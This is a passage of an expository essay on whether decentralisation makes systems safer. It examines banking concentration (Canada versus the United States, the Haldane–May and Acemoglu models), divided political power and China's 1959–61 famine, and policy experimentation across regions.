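All of these studies compared many species with few, rather than a decentralised system with a centrally run one, and a plant is only loosely analogous to a decision centre. In most of the experiments, researchers acted as a central authority that created and maintained the diversity. They chose which species to sow and repeatedly weeded out any others.

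## Are many small banks safer than a few large ones?

Banks offer a more direct test than crops or algae, because each bank is a decision centre run by people, and similar countries have allowed very different numbers of banks. The test compares many centres with a few rather than with a single one, because even the largest Canadian bank cannot command its rivals.

### Canada and the United States

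For much of American history, the typical bank was a unit bank, meaning it had a single office. The states chartered most banks and kept out branches of out-of-state banks, and many also stopped their own banks from opening branches. In Canada, only the federal government could charter banks, which could then open branches nationwide. By 1920, five large banks dominated Canadian banking.

| Crisis | United States | Canada |
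|---|---|---|
| 1907–08 | Nationwide panic, and banks stopped paying out coin | One bank failed, without a panic |
| 1930–33 | About 9,000 of some 25,000 banks suspended business | None of about ten banks failed |
| 2008–09 | Bank failures and government bailouts | No failures or bailouts |

*Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2011) compares how American and Canadian bankers reacted to a failure. In October 1907 the Knickerbocker Trust, a large, lightly regulated New York company that took deposits, collapsed. The city's national banks would not help the other trust companies, which they felt had grown at their expense, and the panic spread to the whole banking system. Three months later the Sovereign Bank of Canada was insolvent after losing money on American securities. Twelve other banks guaranteed all its debts and divided its branches among themselves.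 The twelve banks lost nothing in the end, because Canadian law made a failed bank's shareholders pay in extra money. A dozen bankers in one association can agree on such a rescue much more easily than thousands who don't know each other.

However, Canadian depositors were not always safer. Between 1881 and 1900 they lost an average of 0.16% of their deposits a year, compared with 0.15% in the United States. They lost less than American depositors in the periods before and after, about 0.07% a year compared with 0.21% from 1865 to 1880, and 0.01% compared with 0.05% from 1901 to 1920. Fewer than 20 Canadian banks caused losses between 1870 and 1925, compared with hundreds in the United States, but each was a much larger part of its country's banking system. Canada's main advantage was that one bank's failure did not set off runs on the others, so it had less systemic failure even when the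 risk to each depositor was about the same.

Canada's banks may also have been weaker in the 1930s than their record suggests. Lawrence Kryzanowski and Gordon Roberts argued in 1993 that the banks stayed open because regulators were lenient, not because the banks were solvent. Canada's economy also shrank about as much as the American one during the Depression, even though its banks stayed open.

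### Four explanations for Canada's record

Bordo and colleagues think choices made in the early nineteenth century explain both the early panics and the crisis of 2008. Small American banks could not finance railways or national industries, so companies raised money by selling shares and bonds through investment banks. This left the United States with a large "shadow banking" sector of firms that do much of what banks do under lighter regulation. It later included money market funds, which pay interest on savings that people can withdraw at any time. By January 2008 these funds held nearly six times as much as ordinary checking accounts. In Canada, the big banks bought most of the mortgage lenders and securities dealers, so the banks' regulator came to oversee those firms too.

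This history combines several causes, which did not all operate at the same time. Comparing their dates helps to separate them.

**Geographical diversification** probably mattered most in the early crises. In parts of the Midwest and South, all of a unit bank's loans might depend on the price of one crop. A Canadian bank with branches in several provinces could offset losses from a bad harvest in one province with profits from another, which is the portfolio effect inside a single firm. But diversification explains little about the 2008 crisis, when some American banks had branches from coast to coast and the worst trouble began among investment banks and funds. Diversified banks may also use their extra safety to take more risk. The economist Mark Carlson found in 2004 that American banks with branches were more likely to fail in the Depression than unit banks.

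**A single regulator** cannot explain the early record, because Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions dates from 1987 and Canada regulated its banks only lightly before then. It explains 2008 better. The office required more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) than international rules did, and stopped banks from hiding risks in separate companies. The United States had several regulators, and a bank that disliked one set of rules could sometimes switch to another. American banks and brokers as a group borrowed less, relative to their capital, than Canadian banks, but the danger came from investment banks that borrowed far more than the average.

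**Mortgage rules** also matter mainly for the 2008 crisis, since Canadian banks could not make mortgage loans until 1954. A typical American mortgage fixed the interest rate for 30 years, so a bank that kept the loan would lose money if it later had to pay depositors more. Banks therefore bundled mortgages and sold them to investors, who held more than half of all American mortgages by 2000. The usual Canadian mortgage came up for renewal every five years, so the homeowner bore the risk of higher rates. Canadian banks sold only about 10% of their mortgages, so they had more reason to care whether borrowers could repay.

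Canadian banks long faced limited competition. Bordo and colleagues call the arrangement a "grand bargain" in which the government protected the banks from new rivals and they accepted strict regulation in return. A bank with secure profits has more to lose by taking big risks. Limited competition may also have slowed innovation and made services more expensive, although the same researchers had earlier found no sign that Canadian banks charged wider interest margins between 1880 and 1980.

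Limits on issuing banknotes also helped cause the American panics, and these limits had nothing to do with the number of banks. Farmers needed extra cash every autumn to pay harvest workers. Canadian banks could print more banknotes against their general assets, and the amount in circulation rose by about 15% each autumn. American national banks could issue notes only if they held government bonds to match, so rural banks withdrew cash from New York instead. This pushed up interest rates and left the city's banks short of reserves every autumn. If American unit banks had been free to print notes as Canadian banks did, some of the panics might have been milder.

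This comparison of two countries refutes the claim that more decision centres always make a system safer, but it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### Evidence from other countries

*Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. It measured concentration as the share of bank assets held by a country's three largest banks. It found that systemic banking crises were less likely in more concentrated systems, even after controlling for economic conditions, regulation and the quality of national institutions.

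The same study found more fragility in countries whose rules restricted competition, which is evidence against the idea that competition is dangerous. Concentration is also different from a lack of competition, since a country can have a few large banks that compete hard, or many small ones that each dominate a town. In related work, Beck and Demirgüç-Kunt offer suggestive evidence that concentrated systems have larger and better-diversified banks. This favours diversification over limited competition as an explanation for Canada's record. They also found no sign that official capital rules or other prudential regulations made crises less likely. This weakens the case for regulation, although a written rule is weak evidence of how strictly regulators enforce it.

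These data end a decade before 2008, when some highly concentrated systems failed. Iceland's three main banks had grown to roughly ten times the country's annual output, and all three collapsed within about a week in October 2008. Much of their debt was in foreign currencies, which Iceland's central bank could not print. In Ireland, a handful of banks had lent heavily on property. The government guaranteed their debts in September 2008 and eventually put in about €64 billion. Both countries had a single main financial regulator, so concentration and unified regulation were not enough to produce Canada's result. Small countries may also gain less from nationwide branches, because one property crash can affect every branch.

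A very large bank can be too big to fail, because its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels forced to rescue it. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge the bank less interest and watch it less closely. The bank can then take bigger risks, and taxpayers bear part of any loss. Such a bank may grow because it is already large rather than because it is well run. Haldane and May call this "survival of the fattest" in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*. They recommend that regulators set higher capital requirements for the banks whose failure would harm the system most, instead of aiming for the same chance of failure at every bank.

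Splitting up large banks would not remove the problem if the smaller banks all took the same risks. American savings banks, most of them small, held long-term mortgages at low rates when inflation pushed interest rates up in the 1970s. More than a thousand eventually failed, and taxpayers paid much of the cost. In 2007, the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer called this kind of problem "too many to fail". A government that would let one small bank close may rescue a hundred that fail together, which gives each small bank a reason to copy the others.

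### Five banks and five assets

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, the ecologist who had derived the stability limit for random communities, use a simple model to show how diversification can make every bank safer but make all of them more likely to fail together. Their model has *N* banks and *N* kinds of asset, whose values vary independently. Each asset has a small probability *ε* of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail.

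Suppose each of *N* banks holds a different asset. Any one bank fails with probability *ε*, and all fail together with probability *εᴺ*. If instead every bank divides its money equally among all the assets, the banks are identical and either all survive or all fail. Haldane and May give the probability that they fail as *Nᴺεᴺ*/*N*!, where *N*! means 1 × 2 × … × *N*. The results for five banks and an *ε* of 1% are as follows.

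| | Each bank holds a different asset | All banks hold the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 384 million |
| All five banks fail | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 384 million |

With the same mix, total collapse is about 26 times as likely, but each bank is nearly four million times safer.

The figure of 26 assumes that each asset is equally likely to end up at any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and that a bank fails when its average asset is worth less than 0.01. If five banks each hold a different asset, they all fail only if every asset ends below 0.01. If each bank instead holds an equal mix of all five assets, they all fail whenever the five values add up to less than 0.05. This includes every case in which the first five banks would all fail, plus others, such as one asset ending at 0.03 and the rest near zero. Joint failure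 is therefore 5⁵/5!, or about 26, times as likely when the banks are identical.

Haldane and May stress that systemic risk is much larger when banks are alike. But identical banks are the worse choice only if a total collapse does enough more harm than scattered failures. If a period in the model is a year, the five different banks would have about one failure every 20 years, while the identical ones would almost never fail. If the harm from each failure adds up unless all five banks fail, the collapse of all five would have to do about 20 million times as much harm as the failure of one before it was better for the banks to differ.

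The result changes if failures are more common. With two banks and an *ε* of 10%, both fail in 1% of years if they hold different assets and in 2% if they hold the same mix. With different assets, exactly one bank fails in another 18% of years. Holding different assets is therefore better if losing both banks costs more than 18 times as much as losing one.

The harm from bank failures tends to grow faster than the number of banks that fail. If one bank closes, the others can take on its customers, but if they all close, firms can't borrow or pay wages, and people who took no risk with their money lose their jobs. Each bank wants to diversify for its own safety, but this can leave the banks holding similar assets, and the public may be safer if they differ. A regulator could compromise by letting each bank spread its money over several assets while discouraging them all from choosing the same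 ones.

Haldane and May argue that banks became more alike before 2008. Banks came to depend on the same sources of short-term funding, bought similar bundles of loans and used the same kind of statistical model to measure their risks. They did this to diversify, which made sense for each bank individually. As tentative evidence that the similarity did harm, Haldane and May note that the five largest hedge funds, which had more freedom to differ from one another, were in much less trouble than the five largest banks. But hedge funds differ from banks in other ways, such as having no ordinary depositors.

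### Can a toy model guide policy?

In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that tiny changes in the assumptions of such models can reverse their results. He compared relying on them to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of an airliner, and wanted them rigorously tested against financial data before anyone based policy on them. He was specifically criticising another model that Haldane and May had borrowed, in which markets become unstable as traders create more kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). Its creators had themselves said that it needed improvement before it could describe real markets.

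The five-bank model has the same weakness. If we add a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that ruins every asset at once, the risk of total collapse is about one in a million whether the banks differ or all hold the same mix. Holding the same mix raises that risk by only a quarter of one percent, and each bank is still far safer with it, so there is almost no reason left to make the banks differ. However, the original model may understate the danger of similarity because it leaves out the effect of forced sales. When identical banks run short of money, they all try to sell the same assets, which drives prices down and deepens their losses.

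Johnson's piece appeared beside a defence by the economist Thomas Lux, who argued that regulators had made a worse mistake by studying banks one at a time. Lux thought that networks with similar structures might behave alike even in very different fields, but he also wanted researchers to move beyond toy models and measure the real links between banks. The two positions are compatible. The model is good evidence that making each bank safer need not make the system safer, but regulators can't use it to work out how different from each other banks should be.

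### When links absorb a loss and when they spread it

Failure can also spread between banks that hold quite different assets, and Haldane and May describe three ways. A failing bank may not repay what it borrowed from other banks. It may sell assets in a hurry, which lowers their price for everyone who holds them. Frightened banks may also stop lending to one another, and each one that calls in its loans pushes others to do the same. Losses on unpaid loans shrink as they spread because several lenders share them, but the effects of falling prices and of banks refusing to lend don't. Haldane and May consider falling prices almost certainly more important than unpaid loans.

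*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that the effect of unpaid loans depends on the size of the loss. In the paper's model, banks borrow from one another to invest in projects that pay off at two later dates. All debts fall due at the first date, and a bank that is short of money has to abandon its project early, for less than it is worth. It must pay its depositors and other outside creditors first, and the banks that lent to it share whatever is left. If they are not repaid in full, they may be unable to pay their own debts.

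A simplified example with invented numbers shows the pattern. Ten banks of equal size can each absorb a loss of 2. One fails, causing a total loss of either 9 or 27 to the banks that lent to it. In the ring, each bank has borrowed from only one other. In the other two layouts, each bank has borrowed equally from several banks, which are either all the rest of the system or all the rest of its group.

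| Loss passed on | All ten banks linked | Ring of ten | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 bank fails | 5 banks fail | 5 banks fail |
| 27 | 10 banks fail | 10 banks fail | 5 banks fail |

When all ten banks are linked, a loss of 9 at one bank is shared among the other nine. Each loses 1, which it can bear because it can absorb up to 2. In the ring, the first lender takes the whole 9, absorbs 2 and fails, passing on 7. Three more banks fail before the remaining loss is small enough for the next to absorb. But the nine banks can absorb only 18 between them. If the loss is 27 and all the banks are linked, each loses 3, and the links that protected them from the smaller loss make them all fail. With a loss this large, some banks survive only if the ten are split into two groups with no links between them.

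Acemoglu and colleagues prove this kind of reversal for their more general model. When a shock is below a certain size, the fully linked network is the safest and the ring is the most fragile. Above that size, dense links spread failure, and networks whose groups are only weakly linked to one another are much safer. The springtail experiment found a similar benefit when heavy damage struck one patch. The proof assumes banks with equal total debts and claims and treats their lending as fixed, but real banks can stop lending when they see trouble coming.

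Separating the banks can keep some of them open, but it leaves more of the loss to depositors and other outside creditors. In the example, with two groups of five, only four other banks absorb any of the loss, so 19 of the 27 falls on those creditors. Linking all ten banks reduces the creditors' share to 9, but every bank fails. People who care most about keeping some banks open will prefer the separate groups, but depositors of the first bank may not.

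Acemoglu and colleagues remark that weakly linked networks resemble the old American unit banks, which had close ties within a region and few outside it. On that reasoning, unit banking should have contained large shocks, but the regions were also linked through New York. Country banks could keep part of their reserves at banks in larger cities, which could in turn deposit part of theirs in New York, where six banks held most of the money and lent it to stock-market investors. When country banks became nervous, they all withdrew money from the same few places. The United States had thousands of separately run banks with very little local diversification and a shared dependence on New York, which left the system exposed to both small and large shocks.

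Since 2008, regulators have created hubs in the derivatives market by making more trades pass through central counterparties. A central counterparty stands between the buyer and the seller and owes each of them what the other had promised, so if one trader fails, its trading partners need not bear the loss directly. This replaces many direct links between traders with something like Baran's star. Haldane and May expected it to lower the risk, provided the central counterparty was extremely robust, because its failure could reach every bank that traded through it.

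## Do states with divided power avoid disasters?

A bad government can do more harm than a bad bank, and its citizens can't easily move to another one. Political thinkers have often recommended dividing power for this reason, but "divided power" can mean any of the following:

- democracy, in which voters can remove the people in charge
- checks within the central government, such as a second chamber or a court that can strike down laws
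- devolution, which lets regional governments make some decisions themselves.

A country can have any of these without the others. New Zealand is a democracy with a single chamber of parliament and no states or provinces, so a government with a majority faces few formal checks. In the Republic of Venice, councils could overrule the head of state, but only men from noble families could sit on them. In China, local governments do most of the public spending, although the Communist Party chooses their leaders.

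### Why fewer leaders mean more variable results

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, argues that centralised societies have more variable results than decentralised ones, both good and bad. Sah compares a society's politicians, planners and senior officials to investment managers who divide its wealth among themselves and invest it independently. Some are more able than others, but nobody can reliably tell which in advance. Having more managers leaves the average return the same but makes it vary less, because their good and bad results partly offset each other (the portfolio effect).

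Suppose that an able leader makes the economy grow by 5% a year and an incompetent one makes it shrink by 3%, and that half of all leaders are able. Under a single ruler, the economy has an even chance of either result, so average growth is 1%. If ten leaders each control a tenth of the economy, average growth is still 1%, but the economy shrinks by more than 2% only if at least nine are incompetent, which has a probability of about 1%. Growth above 4% becomes just as unlikely. As with harvests, this works only if the leaders' mistakes are independent.

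Results also vary more when one person chooses everyone's successors. Suppose an organisation has ten managers, and a good manager picks a good successor 80% of the time while a bad one does so 40% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers will be good, whoever chooses them. If each manager chooses only their own successor, there is about a 2% chance that at least seven of the ten are bad at once. If one chief fills all ten posts, including the chief's own, the chance is about 13%, because a bad chief usually appoints a mostly bad team.

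Large swings matter most when a country cannot easily recover from the worst of them. Sah's example is a country whose credit rating falls so far that it has to abandon projects and pay very high interest for years. One bad dictator can quickly push a country to that point, and abler successors then have to deal with the damage.

A defender of centralised rule could reply that a society with few leaders will choose them more carefully, as imperial China did with its elaborate examinations for officials. Sah answers that candidates learn to pass these tests through coaching, and that the tests change more slowly than the abilities a country needs. A larger group of leaders is more likely to include someone with the abilities that turn out to matter.

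Sah's historical evidence is informal. Sah contrasts Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore with Idi Amin's Uganda, and observes that most developing countries had highly centralised governments in the four decades before 1991 but only a handful did well. However, something else, such as a recent war, could have caused both the dictatorships and the slow growth.

### What happens when a leader dies

A better test would look at changes of leader that were unrelated to the economy. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. It compares growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries.

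Growth changed more than usual after leaders died in office. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong, who died in 1976, and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel and 2.4% after his death. Using all 57 deaths, Jones and Olken estimate that raising a leader's quality by one standard deviation adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, while in democracies they detected no effect. On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a death, as we would expect if some successors were better and others worse.

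Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found that leaders mattered most in countries without political parties, and found no effect in those with parties. The effect was also much stronger where there was no legislature. Even an unelected legislature may therefore restrain a ruler, although the groups of countries compared are small, and rulers who tolerate a legislature may differ from others in many ways.

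Jones and Olken measured growth, which is only indirect evidence about disasters. They found no unusual changes in wars when leaders died, but wars may have been too rare for the test to detect any. *Leader Value Added* points out that their method shows leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular leader. When a country prospers under an autocrat, the method therefore can't show whether the autocrat deserves the credit.

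### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

Mao's government also presided over the deadliest famine in history. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and most of the deaths were in the countryside. By the late 1950s the state controlled how people produced, stored and distributed food. It had banned private grain stores and private trade and prevented peasants from leaving their villages, so they had few other ways to get food if officials took too much grain.

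Food production per person fell by about 15% in 1959, and the government blamed the famine on bad weather. But Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that even after the state took its share, rural areas kept about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what they estimate people needed to survive. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others. The paper also found that during the famine, unlike in other years, death rates were higher where people produced more food per head.

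Meng and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions because it expected them to have more to spare. It could not easily change the quota when a harvest was bad. The following invented example, in kilograms of grain per person, shows the result.

| | Fertile province | Poor province |
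|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 280 |
| Quota set in advance | 150 | 30 |
| Amount the planners expect to leave | 250 | 250 |
| Actual harvest, 30% below expectations | 280 | 196 |
| Amount left after the quota | 130 | 166 |

If people need 140 kilograms to survive and the provinces have equal populations, there is enough grain for everyone, but people in the fertile province starve. A government that knew the actual harvests could have collected the same total and left 148 kilograms per person in each province.

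Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. They also estimated production from weather and growing conditions, because officials had falsified harvest figures at the time. As another check, they used the 1990 census to find counties where unusually few people born around the time of the famine had survived. The pattern remained.

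The finding supports Hayek's argument that central authorities learn too late what local people already know. The state took too much grain when it collected the 1959 harvest around November. Deaths peaked the following spring, but the government did not respond systematically until the summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain back to the countryside, which by then no other body could have done on the necessary scale.

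### Officials who reported false harvests

The central government also received false information from below. In 1958 it began setting grain targets that were far out of reach. South of the Huai River, the target was 800 catties per mu (6 tonnes per hectare), while the normal yield was about 269 catties (2 tonnes per hectare), according to Bowdoin College's *Crop Procurement*. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) uses the geographical boundaries between targets to estimate their effect, and finds that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960.

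Officials had reason to fear admitting they had missed a target. In 1957 and 1958, the party condemned nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them government employees. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, a working paper by He and Wu (2025), compares about 1,400 counties. Where the purge had been heavier, the remaining officials exaggerated harvests more, the state took more grain, and more people died. Exaggerated local reports inflated the national grain figure by 88% in 1958. According to He and Wu, farmers had too little grain left to live on, whereas Meng and colleagues find that there was enough on average. But both teams blame the state for taking too much from the places that starved.

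The hope of promotion may have had the same effect as fear. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked just below them. They argued that alternate members took more grain because they had more to gain from promotion, and that political rank could explain about 17% of the excess death rate. However, the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and reports that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperror Strikes Back*, found a larger difference between leaders ranked just above and just below the line separating full from alternate members. This supports the original claim, but the 17% figure doesn't deserve much weight until an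 independent researcher confirms the result.

These studies all compare places within one dictatorship, so they cannot show how a divided government would have handled the same harvests. But they suggest that letting local officials decide more is not enough to prevent disaster. Mao bypassed the central planners and relied on local officials, who could choose how much to exaggerate their harvests. Unlike Sah's independent managers, these officials all depended on the same party for promotion and safety, so they tended to make the same error.

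### Sen's claim about famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He reasoned that elections and a free press put pressure on a government to keep voters from starving, and that reporters will reveal a food shortage even if officials hide it. India had a major famine in 1943 under British rule, but has had none on that scale since independence in 1947, despite severe droughts. During the famine in Mao's China, no newspaper or opposition party could contradict the official harvest figures.

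Critics have proposed several counterexamples. In 2009 the political scientist Olivier Rubin discussed food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sudan also had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed many people in the south during a civil war. Sen's defenders can fairly say that these disasters were much smaller than China's. Saying that the countries were not functioning democracies is a weaker defence, because Sen's claim becomes true by definition if a famine is enough to disqualify a democracy.

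Democracies also tend to be richer, and rich countries rarely have famines whoever governs them. India is therefore better evidence for Sen's claim than Sweden, because it was still poor when its major famines stopped. But Sen didn't think democracy protected Indians from ordinary hunger. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. Journalists and opposition politicians find it easier to draw attention to a sudden famine than to decades of widespread malnutrition.

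Sen's argument supports elections and a free press rather than devolution. During droughts, India's central government moved grain from states with a surplus to states with a shortage, which the states might not have arranged among themselves.

### Unified China and divided Europe

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that China became unified because it faced one severe threat, from the nomads to its north, while Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and remained divided. In their model, a unified empire can keep taxes lower than rival states can, so its population grows faster in peacetime. But it is more vulnerable to shocks, especially invasion, because the whole country depends on one defence.

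The historical record broadly fits the model. The Mongols conquered all of China in the thirteenth century, and the Manchus did so in the seventeenth, after a rebellion overthrew the Ming dynasty. Most estimates put the population loss in each period in the tens of millions. By contrast, the Mongols who invaded Poland and Hungary in 1241 withdrew the following year, and western Europe escaped conquest. However, Chinese population figures come largely from tax registers, and some people who disappeared from them had moved or avoided registration. In Europe, political borders did little to stop the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the population between 1347 and 1351.

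The theory makes the comparison harder to interpret. If China unified because it faced a more dangerous enemy, invasions might have done more damage there even if it had been divided. In a 2014 draft, Ko and colleagues tested their explanation with data on nomadic attacks and the number of regimes in China. Those data can help show that threats led China to unify, but not that unity made invasions more destructive.

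Rivalry between European states may have encouraged invention, but it also led to frequent wars. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed millions of people, mainly in German lands, and the two world wars killed tens of millions more. A single European government would have prevented wars between European states, but not necessarily civil wars. The Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 began in a unified China and probably killed at least 20 million people.

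### Devolution and the pandemic

Devolution divides power less completely, because the regions still belong to one country. In *The Architecture of Government* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Treisman concluded that many arguments for devolution could hold in particular cases but that none was likely to hold in general. He also could not identify observable conditions under which its benefits would outweigh its harms. He objected that central governments can vary their policies by region too, which also applies to Oates's theorem. A federal constitution is not in itself a sign of better government, though a particular reform may still work well, as Ostrom's evidence on small police forces suggests.

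The COVID-19 pandemic hit federal and unitary states at nearly the same time, and neither type did consistently better. In 2020, federal Australia and unitary New Zealand had few deaths, but the federal United States and the unitary United Kingdom had many. Australia and New Zealand could both close their sea and air borders early, which probably mattered more than how they divided power at home. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries found fewer infections where people had more trust in the government and in one another.

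Events within countries show more clearly how devolution could help or hurt. Australian states closed their borders to one another, which helped contain an outbreak that began in Melbourne's quarantine hotels. Victoria, Melbourne's state, had about 820 of Australia's 909 deaths that year. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro opposed restrictions, but the Supreme Court confirmed that states and cities could impose their own. This gave Brazilians some of the protection against a bad leader that Sah describes, although Brazil still had one of the highest death tolls in the world.

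American states bid against one another for scarce ventilators and masks, which central purchasing could have prevented. But the country had already lost several weeks because of a mistake by the central government. In February 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out test kits with a faulty component, and federal rules stopped most laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month.

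### What survives the confounding

Simply counting disasters proves little, because states with divided power are often richer than others and disasters are rare. Suppose states with undivided power averaged one famine a century and states with divided power averaged one every two centuries. Over fifty years, twenty states with undivided power would have about ten famines, and twenty with divided power would have about five. Chance could easily produce that gap even if both groups faced the same risk.

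The evidence on elections and checks is stronger than the evidence on devolution, partly because it does not depend only on such counts. Leaders' deaths occur at nearly random times, so a country's wealth or history can't easily explain the changes in growth that followed. Jones and Olken found that autocrats mattered more than elected leaders even among middle-income countries, which makes wealth less likely to explain the difference. In the Chinese famine, researchers can trace how unrealistic targets caused harm through false reports and excessive quotas.

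This evidence doesn't show that dividing power improves results on average. Elections and checks probably make the worst rulers less destructive, but they may also limit what the best ones can achieve. That is a good trade when a ruler's mistakes could kill millions of people, because later successes can't bring those people back.

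## Do decentralised systems innovate more?

Innovation depends mainly on the best results, unlike protection against bad rulers, which is about avoiding the worst. This is because once one farmer, firm or country finds a better method, the others can copy it.

Suppose ten towns each try a different way of treating sewage, and their results vary independently around the same average, following a bell curve. The best of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. If every town then adopts the best method, they all gain from the variation. As with harvests, a high correlation between results removes most of the benefit. A correlation of *ρ* multiplies the best result's expected lead by √(1 − *ρ*), so at a correlation of 0.9 the best of ten is only about 0.5 standard deviations above average.

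When there are several independent centres, an idea that one rejects can also be taken to another. In the 1480s Christopher Columbus asked the king of Portugal to pay for a voyage west to Asia, and the king's experts advised against it. A Spanish commission rejected the plan too, and Columbus's brother looked for support in England and France, before Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain changed their minds and backed it in 1492. The experts had been right to object, because Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and his crew would probably have starved if they had not reached America first. As in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, one approval was enough for a bad project to go ahead. The voyage made Spain rich, but it was a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas.

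Competition then encourages firms to copy each other, because a firm that ignores a competitor's cheaper method loses customers. Without competitors, a ministry may keep its old method for decades.

A centre has three advantages. It can pay for trials that are too expensive for anyone else. It can make its laboratories share their results, including failures, which a private firm has little reason to tell its rivals about. It also counts a trial's benefit to everyone, so it has no reason to wait for somebody else to run the trial first.

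### States as laboratories

In 1932 Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies. However, Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, argues that states may prefer to let their neighbours experiment.

Suppose a trial of a new welfare scheme costs a state $3 million and has a one-in-four chance of revealing a policy worth $8 million to each of ten states. Each state can expect to gain $2 million from the trial, so none will pay for it alone, although together they can expect to gain $20 million. If the policy were worth $16 million to each state, a state that ran the trial alone could expect to gain $4 million, or $1 million after paying for it. But it could expect to gain the full $4 million if another state ran the trial instead, so all ten may wait.

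States copy one another's laws. Ten adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Strumpf notes that earlier research had not examined whether such copying slows innovation, and uses a model to study the question. In the model, two regions each choose between a familiar policy and an experimental one, and each can learn from the other's results. A central government would have to choose the same policy for both.

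In this model, the centre experiments more than the regions if a policy is likely to work equally well in both regions. Each region then learns the most from its neighbour's trial, so it has the most reason to wait for the neighbour to go first. Adding regions widens the gap. But if there are several new policies to try, the regions may experiment more, because the centre can test only one at a time and each region learns more from trying something different than from repeating its neighbour's trial.

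However, the regions may choose policies that differ too much. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models districts that choose policies partly to discourage their neighbours from free-riding, which also makes the results less useful to others. In this model, letting districts experiment before a central government harmonises policy can help. The districts then compete to set the policy that everyone will adopt, so they may experiment more and choose policies that would suit the others. Both papers offer reasons to doubt Brandeis's argument, but neither measures how often real states hold back from experimenting.

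### Trying a reform in one county first

The central government in Strumpf's model cannot test a policy in one region, but real governments sometimes do. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005) argue in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* that how easily a government can do this depends on how it divides up its work.

The Soviet Union divided the work of running its economy by function. In the 1980s, a farm that wanted to switch from grain to vegetables had to deal with nine ministries, including separate ones for tractors, fertiliser and water. To run a trial in one district, each ministry would have had to make an exception to its national arrangements, and Moscow would have had to coordinate the exceptions. China divided the work mainly by region. A county government ran most of the services its farms needed, so it could change them together without disrupting the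 next county. Qian and colleagues call the Soviet arrangement a U-form and the Chinese one an M-form, after the unitary and multi-divisional structures of large companies.

Their model also shows when a government should skip the trial. Suppose a reform has a probability *p* of being good. If it is good, it adds *R* a year to output in the regions outside the trial, and if it is bad, it subtracts *R* for a year before the government drops it. Introducing it in those regions costs *C*. Acting at once brings an average of (2*p* − 1)*R* − *C* in the first year. Waiting a year for the trial costs an average of *pδC*, because the government pays only if the trial succeeds, and *δ*, a number slightly below 1, allows for the delay. Acting at once is therefore better when *p* is greater than

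(*R* + *C*) / (2*R* + *δC*).

If *C* equals *R* and *δ* is 0.9, the threshold is about 69%. A regional structure is most useful for reforms that will probably fail. When success is likely, the functional structure does better, because each specialised office does its job once for the whole country.

China's farm reforms fit the first prediction. In the late 1970s, officials in a few of the country's more than 2,000 counties let households farm for themselves instead of collectively. About 14% of rural households did so in 1980, 45% in 1981, 80% in 1982 and over 98% in 1984. The Soviet government, by contrast, announced its farm reform for the whole country at once, in 1989. Steel fits the second prediction, since the technology was well known. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967, while China's rose from 13.3 million in 1969 to only 61.6 million in 1989.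 But other differences between the two countries may explain these results, and the steel comparison covers different decades.

Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman, however, examine several arguments that credit decentralisation with China's growth in *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?*, including the one about local experiments, and find none convincing. They give more weight to a struggle in Beijing between supporters and opponents of markets. The early farm reforms give this view some support, because the provincial leaders who backed them, Wan Li in Anhui and Zhao Ziyang in Sichuan, had allies at the top of the party and soon moved to senior posts in the capital.

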